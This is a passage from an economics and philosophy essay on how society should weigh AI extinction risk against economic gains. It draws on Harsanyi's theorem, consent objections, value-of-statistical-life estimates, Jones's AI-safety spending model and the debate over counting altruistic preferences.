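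The sum can go against the majority's preference because it reflects how much each person stands to gain or lose. Peitler and Schlag illustrate why this can be right with an example they credit to Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one policy and 1,000 under another, but under the first policy a fifth child dies of an illness that the second would cure. Four of the five children prefer the first policy, though it is clearly worse. Ana's case is less clear because the large stake is a gain in wealth, while everyone's life is at risk.

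A median rule, which here gives the same result as a majority vote, would set the cutoff at 4.9%. In a single choice, a weighted sum gives the same cutoff if Ana has about 5% of the total share and Ben and Carla split the rest equally. Following the strictest person would mean giving Carla all the weight, which strong Pareto forbids.

Comparing several choices can show that neither the median rule nor the strictest-person rule uses fixed weights. In the earlier example of three AI policies that each favour a different person, the individual cutoffs under every policy are 50%, 4.8% and 4.8%, so both rules set the limit at 4.8%. A weighted average can be that low only if the person with the 50% cutoff has no weight. Each person has the 50% cutoff under one of the policies, so fixed weights would have to be zero for everyone. Equal weights would set the cutoff at 26.8% for every policy.

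### No separate margin of caution

Under the theorem, a regulator cannot accept the weighted sum and then lower the cutoff to be on the safe side. Suppose every citizen has a cutoff of 5%, and the regulator sets it at 2.5%. At a risk of 4%, every citizen would prefer to go ahead and the regulator would prevent it, which violates the Pareto condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read that condition as an expression of individualism, the view that moral evaluation depends only on how good prospects are for individuals and that the state has no interests of its own to add.

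The conflict is harder to see when people disagree, because lowering the cutoff for Ana, Ben and Carla from 13.9% to 7% does not override a unanimous preference. It has the same effect as cutting Ana's weight from a third to about 11% and dividing the rest equally between Ben and Carla. Society would then have to use the same weights in its other decisions, including those unrelated to extinction. If it returned to equal weights whenever the danger was smaller, its choices together would no longer fit a single weighted sum.

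The regulator may still have good reasons to be strict. If AI companies underestimate the danger, the regulator should use a higher p than they do, but the cutoff stays the same. If citizens themselves dread a shared disaster more than the same number of separate deaths, their utilities can already reflect this.

### Imposing risk on the unwilling

Even if the sum favours going ahead at a 10% risk, Ben and Carla can object that society is exposing them to a risk of death they refuse. Häggström compares AI development to a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. The driver asks for permission, but Häggström says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake.

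With many other risks, each person can choose whether to take them. Ana can climb mountains while Carla stays at home. But nobody can opt out of extinction, so if Ana takes that risk, she imposes it on Carla too. The weighted sum sets Ana's expected gain against Carla's expected loss as if the same person had both, and it gives no special importance to whether Carla agreed.

Utilitarians can reply that refusing AI also imposes a loss. Ana is indifferent between life without AI and AI with a 35% risk of extinction, so stopping a programme with a 10% risk is as bad for her as raising its risk from 10% to 35%. Going ahead is as bad for Ben as raising the risk from 4.9% to 10%, and for Carla as raising it from 1.9% to 10%. If Ben and Carla stop the programme, they impose the largest of these three losses on Ana.

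In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives a version of this reply in which refusing the risk leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and AI would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept any risk of immediate extinction below 97%. If AI added just 20 years, the limit would still be 33%.

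These figures treat the thousandth year of life as no less valuable than the next one. Even with Jones's more cautious assumptions, though, Ben and Carla would accept a 10% risk if AI halved mortality. So these three people agree in the case where refusing AI would mean many more deaths. They disagree in the original example because AI offers only faster growth there. Refusal would deprive Ana of wealth, while going ahead could kill Ben and Carla. The utilitarian has to defend weighing her wealth against their lives by pointing out that Ana would risk her own life for the same wealth.

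Ana also couldn't pay Ben and Carla to accept a 10% risk. In Jones's model, their cutoffs would stay below 10% even if their consumption became infinite. They might accept the risk if they also stood to live longer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent and for misjudging what people want. Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, but cites no survey. If that is right, most individual cutoffs would be very low, and the weighted sum can take this into account. The complaint about consent would apply even if Bostrom had measured everyone's preferences correctly.

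It is hard to say what consent would require. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to banning the technology. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This would limit how many people face the risk without agreeing to it, but the objection would still hold for those people. In the three-person society, two people would agree to a 4% risk, and Carla would face it despite refusing.

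Someone who thinks consent matters in its own right can accept the weighted sum and still object to acting on it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk distinguish the utilitarian claim that the good is the sum of well-being from the claim that the right act is the one that maximises the good. Harsanyi's theorem supports only the first claim. So a person can consistently hold that AI with a 10% risk is better for Ana, Ben and Carla taken together, but that nobody has the right to impose it on Ben and Carla.

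## What does extinction risk cost if we add up the value of present lives?

Governments already weigh risks of death against economic benefits when they set rules for roads, factories and air pollution. Economists estimate how much money people would give up for a little more safety, and governments add up the amounts without comparing people's utilities. Measuring everyone's losses in dollars also sets the welfare weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

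### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), though few people, if any, would agree to die for that sum. The VSL is what a person would pay for a small cut in risk, divided by the size of the cut.

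Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and what buyers spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

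Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, set out the standard theory. In its simplest form, a person survives the year with probability p, gets utility u(c) from consumption c if alive, and gets 0 if dead, so expected utility is p × u(c). If the chance of survival rises by a small amount d, expected utility rises by d × u(c). Paying m dollars lowers it by about m × p × u′(c), where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, meaning the utility of one more dollar. At the most the person would pay, the gain and the loss are equal:

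m = d × u(c) / (p × u′(c)).

Dividing by d gives the VSL, u(c) / (p × u′(c)). The VSL is high if life is good or if an extra dollar adds little to it. The full theory also allows for money left to heirs, but extinction would leave no heirs.

### Richer people count for more

A cut in extinction risk protects everyone at once, so its value is the sum of what each person would pay. By the formula above, each person would pay their gain in expected utility, d × u(c), multiplied by 1/(p × u′(c)). The total is therefore a weighted sum of utility gains, as in Harsanyi's theorem. When ordinary risks of death are low, p is close to 1, and each person's welfare weight is about 1 divided by their marginal utility of consumption. If we change the unit in which we measure a person's utility, this weight changes to compensate.

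These weights favour the rich, to whom an extra dollar matters less. With γ = 2 and Jones's utility function, three people with different incomes compare as follows:

| Yearly consumption | Utility of a year | Welfare weight | Value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 | 0.25 | $50,000 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 1 | $240,000 |
| $80,000 | 6.5 | 4 | $1,040,000 |

On this scale, the richest person's year is 30% better than the poorest person's but counts for 21 times as much. Broome (2022) objects in *How to value a person's life* that the same method gives lives in poor countries lower priority only because money is worth more to people there.

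The weights also affect how much AI risk society accepts. These three people have individual cutoffs of 10%, 4.9% and 2.4%. Equal weights would give a social cutoff of 5.7%, but the weights in the table give 3.2%, because the richest person is also the most cautious.

The Department of Transportation publishes one VSL each year for rich and poor alike. A single figure avoids ranking lives by income, but it can conflict with the Pareto condition. If people who live on $20,000 a year had to pay $100,000 for each year of life that a safety rule saved, all of them would refuse. The rule would still pass an official test that valued each year of life at $240,000.

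Ana, Ben and Carla have the same income, and in Jones's units an extra dollar today gives each of them the same utility. Their weights are therefore equal in those units, and we can express their utilities in years of today's consumption:

| | Life without AI | AI that goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 349.5 | 538.1 |
| Ben | 325.0 | 341.7 |
| Carla | 316.7 | 322.7 |
| Total | 991.2 | 1,202.5 |

The social cutoff is 1 − 991.2/1,202.5, or 17.6%. Counting everyone's life without AI equally gives a similar cutoff, 16.9%, because the three people place similar values on that life.

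You could not tell from their VSLs alone how much they disagree about AI. To remove a 0.1% risk of death, Ana would pay about $14,000, Ben $13,000 and Carla $12,700, yet their individual cutoffs range from 35% to 1.9%. A VSL measures what people have to lose, but the risk they would accept also depends on what they stand to gain.

### The cost of a 1% risk

At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person in the United States. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing a 1% extinction risk is worth more than the country's annual output. Jones explains that this compares one year's income with all the remaining years of a life, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output.

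Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. So a country can give up that much, though Jones does not suggest that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire risk, and safety spending might remove only part of it. Jones built a model to find the best amount to spend, assuming that companies will develop AI anyway. A typical person has income y over a period of several years and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction then occurs with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it does not occur, the person enjoys the rest of life, which has utility V. The aim is to maximise

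u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the cut in extinction risk that the dollar buys, times the value of the life it protects. The model assumes that everyone is alike and spends the same amount. In reality, anyone who spent money to reduce the risk would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit, so people would spend too little unless they decided together.

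In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Life is worth $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Because people will be older when the danger arrives, and because of discounting, the value falls to about 120 years of consumption. The model's optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changed one assumption at a time:

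| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 |
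| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × T × W < 1, where ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is justified. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

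Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages look far too high for the model's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and remove only a third of the risk, while removing all of it would be worth $100,000.

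The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. Jones measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold. In consistent units, the test for the first dollar gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount of spending in the baseline is zero. The model multiplies risk by the value of life, so a tenfold higher risk would restore the original answers. The best amount would be 15.8% of GDP at an initial risk of 10%, 8.3% at 5%, and zero below about 2.4%.

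The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. The case for large spending may still hold after the correction, since the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. But it requires either a risk of that size or safety measures more effective than the baseline assumes.

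### Other estimates

Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem of units by comparing the total cost and total benefit of a set of measures to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

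This result depends on how well the measures work. Applied to the US economy, Jones's baseline implies that $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. They defend their figure as a low bar and do not derive it from data. This twentyfold disagreement about effectiveness matters more than whether a life is worth $7 million or $14 million.

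The judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in a 2004 book. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One* that Posner put the cost of extinction by an asteroid at $600 trillion. Posner counted six billion deaths at $50,000 each and doubled the total to allow for people not yet born. The price per life was so low because he cut the usual value a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million. As a result, a smaller and more likely asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as extinction.

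Parson found no good reason for the cut. In standard models, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk below about 1 in 1,000 falls in proportion to the risk, so the amount per unit of risk stays constant. Parson also criticised Posner for comparing total spending with total expected losses. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the outcome. Jones's condition avoids this problem because it depends on how much risk the next dollar removes.

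Matheny also estimated the benefits of asteroid defence in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny concluded that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year, even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) used VSL estimates to convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. They found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Separate estimates like this cannot simply be added together because, according to an American Economic Association summary of related research, once society has removed one threat, it is willing to pay somewhat less to remove the next.

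### From a price to an acceptable risk

A value of life also implies a limit on the risk worth taking for faster growth. In Jones's simple model, each year of AI use raises consumption permanently by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption. Both apply to everyone in every future year, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. If v is 6 and AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

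Jones's model assumes that consumption would not grow without AI. An extension written for the effective altruism community drops this assumption, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. If consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points to growth, and the limit on acceptable risk falls to about 1.3%.

Ana, Ben and Carla all start with the same limit, because a year of life today is worth six years of consumption to each of them. They disagree about when to stop. As people get richer, v rises, and it rises faster when γ is higher. If the yearly risk is 1%, each person wants to stop once v reaches 10:

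| | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 37 | 31% |
| Ben | 4.5 | 4% |
| Carla | 2.4 | 2% |

If society keeps the weights based on today's incomes, it stops after 5.3 years, at a total risk of about 5%.

The risk a person would accept depends on their income. With γ = 2, someone who lives on $20,000 a year has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of 4%. Someone who lives on $80,000 has a v of 13 and would accept only 0.8%.

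### When the risk is large

A VSL comes from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by a large risk can give a misleading answer. Suppose Ben's consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for life, and he can pay for safety, or receive compensation for danger, through a permanent change in his consumption:

| Immediate risk of death | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most Ben would pay to remove it | Least Ben would accept to bear it |
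|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |

For a 1% risk, simple multiplication is still close to both the correct payment to avoid the risk and the correct compensation for accepting it. For a 10% risk, it overstates the payment and understates the compensation.

Ben can't pay more than he has, and each further sacrifice hurts him more than the last. Calculations that ignore this limit can produce impossible sums. RealClearScience describes one that values every present and future life at $50,000 and would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy, to prevent an asteroid strike.

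The compensation a person would demand for taking a risk has no such limit. Ben's utility has a ceiling, so if the risk is above about 14%, even infinite consumption would not compensate him for it. Even someone whose utility had no ceiling would demand more and more as death became nearly certain, because they could use the money only if they survived.

For large risks, the answer therefore depends on whether people must pay to be safe or others must pay to endanger them. At a 10% risk, Ben would have to be paid more than five times as much to accept the risk as he would pay to avoid it. Anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis has to choose between the two amounts, and in doing so decides whether people are entitled to be free of the risk.

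### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome raised a related problem in 1978. Suppose a construction project will kill one worker. If nobody knows which worker, each faces a small risk and might accept a modest payment, so the project can pass a cost-benefit test. If everyone knows who will die, that person may refuse any sum, and the project then fails the test even though the number of deaths is the same.

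Hammitt and Treich show that the problem can arise without certain death. Suppose two people each have $100,000, would be sure to survive if nothing changed, and care only about the expected amount of money they will live to spend. A project would give each of them $12,000 and expose each to a 10% risk of death. Each needs $11,111 to accept that risk, so the total cost of $22,222 is less than the total benefit of $24,000, and the project passes. Suppose a medical test then shows that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other none. The person at risk needs $25,000 to accept, which is more than the total benefit, so the project fails. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 and the project raises average expected utility by the same amount.

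Broome argues that money is a poor measure here because its value to people changes with the risk. A 20% risk of death is twice as bad as a 10% risk, but the compensation a person would demand more than doubles because they are less likely to live to spend it. In Broome's view, economists turned to small, anonymous risks to avoid the enormous sums that known victims would demand, but they should have stopped adding up compensation instead.

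Economists reply that they designed the VSL only for risks that are small and similar across people. Hammitt and Treich also show that the paradox disappears if each dollar is weighted by its marginal utility to the person who receives it. In the example, that weight is the person's chance of living to spend the dollar. The weighted cost is 2 × $11,111 × 0.9 = $20,000 with equal risks and $25,000 × 0.8 = $20,000 with unequal risks. The weighted benefit is $21,600 in both cases, so the project passes. This weighting turns the sum of money back into Harsanyi's sum of utilities.

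Broome accepts that what people would pay is useful evidence if economists adjust it for how much money is worth to each person. Defenders of the unadjusted sum want to avoid comparing people's well-being, since nobody can observe utility directly. But Broome points out that the unadjusted sum can rank policy A above policy B and also B above A, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out by requiring the same weights in every choice.

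With extinction, everyone faces the same risk, so there is no single victim to identify. But if the risk is high enough, one person's refusal can still decide the unadjusted sum. No payment would persuade Ben or Carla to accept a 10% risk if consumption were growing by 2% a year anyway, so if society added up the compensation they demanded, it would reject AI at that risk however much Ana gained. With fixed weights based on the value of a dollar to each person today, society would accept any risk up to 17.6%.

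## Is concern for other people counted twice?

The calculations so far treat people as if they care only about their own lives and incomes. But parents who are asked what risk of extinction they would accept will probably think of their children too. If society then adds a child's utility to the parents', the child's life is counted more than once. Whether this changes the risk society accepts depends on who cares about whom, and on what they want for each other.

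### Adding up concern

Let wᵢ be person i's own welfare, meaning how good an outcome is for that person alone. Let kᵢⱼ be the fraction of person j's welfare that person i adds to their own. In a society of three, person 1's utility is

U₁ = w₁ + k₁₂w₂ + k₁₃w₃,

and the other two utilities have the same form. If society adds up the three utilities with equal weights, the total is

(1 + k₂₁ + k₃₁)w₁ + (1 + k₁₂ + k₃₂)w₂ + (1 + k₁₃ + k₂₃)w₃.

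Each person's welfare has a weight equal to the total concern everyone feels for them, including their concern for themselves. If nobody else cares about a person, their weight is 1. If a child's two parents each add half of the child's welfare to their own, the child's weight is 2.

If everyone receives the same total concern, the weights are equal and society ranks options as if everyone were selfish. Suppose AI that goes well gives Ana, Ben and Carla 100 units of welfare each, so that life without AI gives them 65, 95.1 and 98.1. Their cutoffs then depend on whom they care about:

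| | Everyone selfish | Each adds half of both others' welfare | Ana and Ben each add half of Carla's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's cutoff | 35% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Ben's cutoff | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Carla's cutoff | 1.9% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| Social cutoff | 13.9% | 13.9% | 10.9% |

Equal mutual concern brings the three people's cutoffs closer together but leaves the social cutoff at 13.9%. It can also end a disagreement. Ben and Carla would refuse a 10% risk if they were selfish, but with mutual concern they accept it because Ana has so much to gain.

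In the last column, Ana and Ben could be Carla's parents. Carla's welfare now has twice the weight of theirs, and the social cutoff moves towards the risk she would accept. If Ben and Carla both cared about Ana instead, and nobody cared about anyone else, the social cutoff would rise to 19.2%.

Society cannot easily cancel this extra weight. The parents' utilities together already add one full unit of Carla's welfare to the total, so to count everyone's welfare equally, society would have to give Carla's own utility a weight of 0, which strong Pareto forbids. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, does not remove the extra weight either. Each parent's rescaled utility puts two-thirds of its weight on their own welfare and one-third on Carla's, while Carla's puts all of its weight on her own. Her welfare therefore counts two and a half times as much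 as either parent's, and the social cutoff is 9.9%.

Some of what looks like double counting may be a real second benefit. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's fortunes affect how we feel, from commitment, which does not depend on our feelings. If Ben is happier when Carla is, his happiness is part of his own welfare, and society should count it. If he wants her to do well regardless of how it makes him feel, counting his wish gives her welfare extra weight without making anyone else better off. Sympathy also works differently in an extinction than in an ordinary death, because nobody would be left to grieve.

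### What people would pay for each other

Economists faced the same problem when they asked people to put a price on safety. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, cites this result and asks whether a cost-benefit analysis should include the extra amount. Bergstrom had argued in 1982 that the extra amount should be left out if people are pure altruists, who care about other people's welfare as those people judge it.

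The paper's example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets and are thinking of renting a larger apartment. Alice would pay $100 a month for a study, and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. The extra rent is $250. If the altruistic amounts are counted, the benefits come to $300 and the move looks worthwhile. But if they split the rent, both are worse off, because each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and is also sorry that the other has lost $25.

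The $300 includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret that Bob has to pay for it. Once she counts both, her concern for Bob makes the gain or loss from moving larger, but it does not change whether moving is a good bargain. The couple should move only if the rent is below $200, the sum of what each would pay for their own room.

Milgrom (1993) also held, in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, that only the private amounts belong in the sum. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason to value something as any other. Even if so, that does not justify counting Alice's concern for Bob's lounge while ignoring her concern for his budget.

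Bergstrom later qualified the 1982 result. If a project's private benefits exceed its costs, there is some way to share the costs that leaves everyone better off. But a project whose private benefits are less than its costs might also benefit everyone. Suppose Alice cares about Bob's welfare 1.2 times as much as her own, and she could pay $110 for a lounge worth $100 to him. Bob would gain $100 and Alice would gain the equivalent of $10. Both would gain more if she gave him the $110 instead.

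To set such cases aside, Bergstrom considers situations in which no transfer of money would please everyone. Under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, increasing a public good such as safety can then benefit everyone only if the private value of the first small increase is at least equal to its cost. This condition can rule out an increase, but meeting it does not show that a large increase is worthwhile.

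The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 1 without AI, 1.111 if AI goes well and 0 if everyone dies. If they are selfish, each has a cutoff of 1 − 1/1.111, or 10%. If each adds half of the other's welfare, life without AI is worth 1.5 to each and AI that goes well is worth 1.667. The cutoff is still 10%, because concern for the other person raises the potential loss and gain in the same proportion.

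### Concern for safety alone

People may care more about whether others survive than about how rich they become. *Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) found that what people would pay for others' safety should count in full if and only if safety is the only part of others' welfare they care about. If Alice and Bob each cared whether the other had a room but not what the other paid for it, each would value the apartment at $150. At a rent of $125 each, both would be glad to have moved.

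Suppose each of the two people facing the AI decision also values the other's being alive at 0.5, whatever the other's income. Life without AI is then worth 1.5 to each, and AI that goes well is worth 1.611. The cutoff falls to 1 − 1.5/1.611, or 6.9%, because each person has more to lose but no more to gain.

The cutoff falls further as people care about whether more people are alive. Someone who adds 0.5 for each of ten other people being alive has a cutoff of 1.8%, while a pure altruist who cares about ten people with the same prospects still has a cutoff of 10%. So someone who loves many people, but does not much mind whether they get richer, can be very cautious about extinction without being especially averse to risk for themselves.

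Most people's concern probably lies between these extremes. Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of altruism. In a simple case, a person cares about N family members. Let m be their concern for each relative's safety and n their concern for each relative's wealth, both as fractions of their concern for themselves. The value of a statistical life should then be multiplied by

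(1 + Nm)/(1 + Nn).

The numerator is the value of making the whole family safer, and the denominator is the cost of taxing the whole family to pay for it. For a pure altruist, m equals n, so the multiplier is 1. If there is one relative, with m = 0.5 and n = 0, the multiplier is 1.5, and a value of $10 million becomes $15 million. If the person cares more about the relative's wealth than the relative's safety, the multiplier is below 1.

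### What surveys have found

In *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Long (2013) estimated this multiplier by asking 496 people in the United States to divide ten safety products between themselves and one other person. Each product would cut the user's risk of death over the next ten years by 1 in 1,000. The respondents also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.34 safety products but only 2.77 tickets.

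If we divide the number given away by the number kept, as Long does, these averages imply an m of about 0.77 and an n of about 0.38. A person who felt this way about one other person would have an AI cutoff of about 8%, compared with 10% for a selfish person with the same prospects. If they felt this way about ten people, the cutoff would be 5.8%. These cutoffs assume that people would feel about gains from AI as they do about lottery tickets.

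Long simulated a population with the relationships that respondents had described and found that average concern for others' safety was 2.2 times average concern for others' wealth. Long therefore suggests roughly doubling the value of a statistical life. Direct estimates of the multiplier were much less stable, with a median of 7.3 and negative values in 6 of the 25 simulated populations. A negative value would imply that altruists would pay for someone to die. Long's conference abstract gives a multiplier of 1.57.

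A Swedish survey tests more directly whether people are pure altruists. *Benevolence and the value of road safety* (Andersson and Lindberg, 2009) reports on questionnaires sent in 1998 to 1,950 people in the city of Örebro, of whom 55% replied. The questionnaires described an imaginary device that would remove its user's risk of death or severe injury in city traffic, at a yearly rent that varied between respondents. The survey asked some people whether they would rent one for a relative or friend. It then asked those who said yes whether they would instead buy a voucher of the same value, which the other person could spend on the device or anything else.

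A pure altruist has good reason to prefer the voucher, because the recipient can still choose the device. Someone who cares only about the recipient's safety would refuse the voucher. Between 19% and 24% of respondents would rent the device for someone else, but only 14% to 18% of these would switch to the voucher, so just 2.7% to 4.3% of the sample clearly cared about both the other person's safety and their wealth. The authors consider concern for safety the most likely motive, but say that refusing the voucher does not rule out pure altruism.

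The results for children were stronger. Mothers valued a child's safety at two to three times what another group of respondents would pay for their own safety. But respondents valued a public programme that would make everyone in the city safe only 33% to 57% as much as a device for themselves alone. If people cared about others' safety but not others' money, they should have valued the programme more than the device.

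Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, suggest that people put a lower value on tax-funded safety measures because they do not want to force others to pay. They ran an online experiment in Denmark in 2013 with 1,200 respondents in six groups. One group chose between tax-funded road-safety measures that would cut everyone's yearly risk of death. Its answers implied a value of 969 kroner a year for a cut of 1 in 100,000. The researchers told a second group that every other person would pay exactly what the measure was worth to that person. This group, which had no reason to worry about others' tax bills, valued the same cut at 1,307 kroner, about 35% more.

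A third group predicted which measures most Danes would choose, and its predictions implied a value of only 466 kroner. People seem to have lowered their own answers to protect others from a tax, while underestimating how much others wanted the safety. The surveys suggest that people care more about others' safety than about others' wealth, but do not ignore that wealth.

The Danish result also suggests a problem with asking people what AI risk they would accept. Everyone would face the same risk of extinction, just as everyone in the first Danish group would have paid the tax. If people adjust their answers for what they believe others would tolerate, society will count those beliefs, which may be wrong, as well as the others' real tolerances. To avoid this with public projects, Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay for the benefits to themselves, ignoring everyone else. For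 AI, this would mean asking what risk of death people would accept if only their own life and income were at stake. But their answers would leave out the concern for others' safety that Jones-Lee says should count.

### Should society leave some preferences out?

Concern can also be negative. Suppose Ana and Ben dislike Carla, and each subtracts 0.6 of her welfare from their own. A society that adds up all three utilities with equal weights would then give Carla's welfare a total weight of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6, or −0.2, and would treat harm to her as a benefit.

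In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi argues that society should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice when it adds up utilities. He bases utilitarian duties on goodwill towards other people, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, even though society should ignore their hostility.

Harsanyi's writings differ on whether kindness should count. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes parents' sacrifices for their children as genuinely altruistic, and recommends basing utility on the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, which can include kindness. Elsewhere, Harsanyi appears to exclude all concern for others, kind or hostile. If society excludes only hostile preferences, Ana and Ben's love for Carla stays in the sum, and the social cutoff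 stays at 10.9%.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude kindness as well. He distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves will have, from external preferences, about what other people will have (Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). He called it double counting to include external preferences, because a person's prospects would then depend on how much others liked them. Excluding external preferences would return the social cutoff to 13.9%. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring part of what people want is undercounting. Chang uses Dworkin's distinction but agrees that the phrase "double counting" does not settle the question, since using it assumes that external preferences should not count.

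Another objection to editing preferences is that it undermines the reason for accepting the Pareto condition, which is that overruling everyone at once is hard to justify. If society applies the condition to edited preferences, it can still overrule the preferences everyone actually has. The two people who care about each other's survival both have a cutoff of 6.9%, but if society leaves out that concern, its cutoff is 10%. At a risk of 8%, it would go ahead with AI against the wishes of both.

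Excluding only malice doesn't always cause this problem. In the example of Ana and Ben's malice, society can count everyone's welfare equally by giving Carla's utility a weight of 2.2 and the others' a weight of 1. All the weights are positive, so society still follows every unanimous preference. Two people could both prefer an outcome that is worse for both of them only if at least one of them cared more about hurting the other than about their own welfare.

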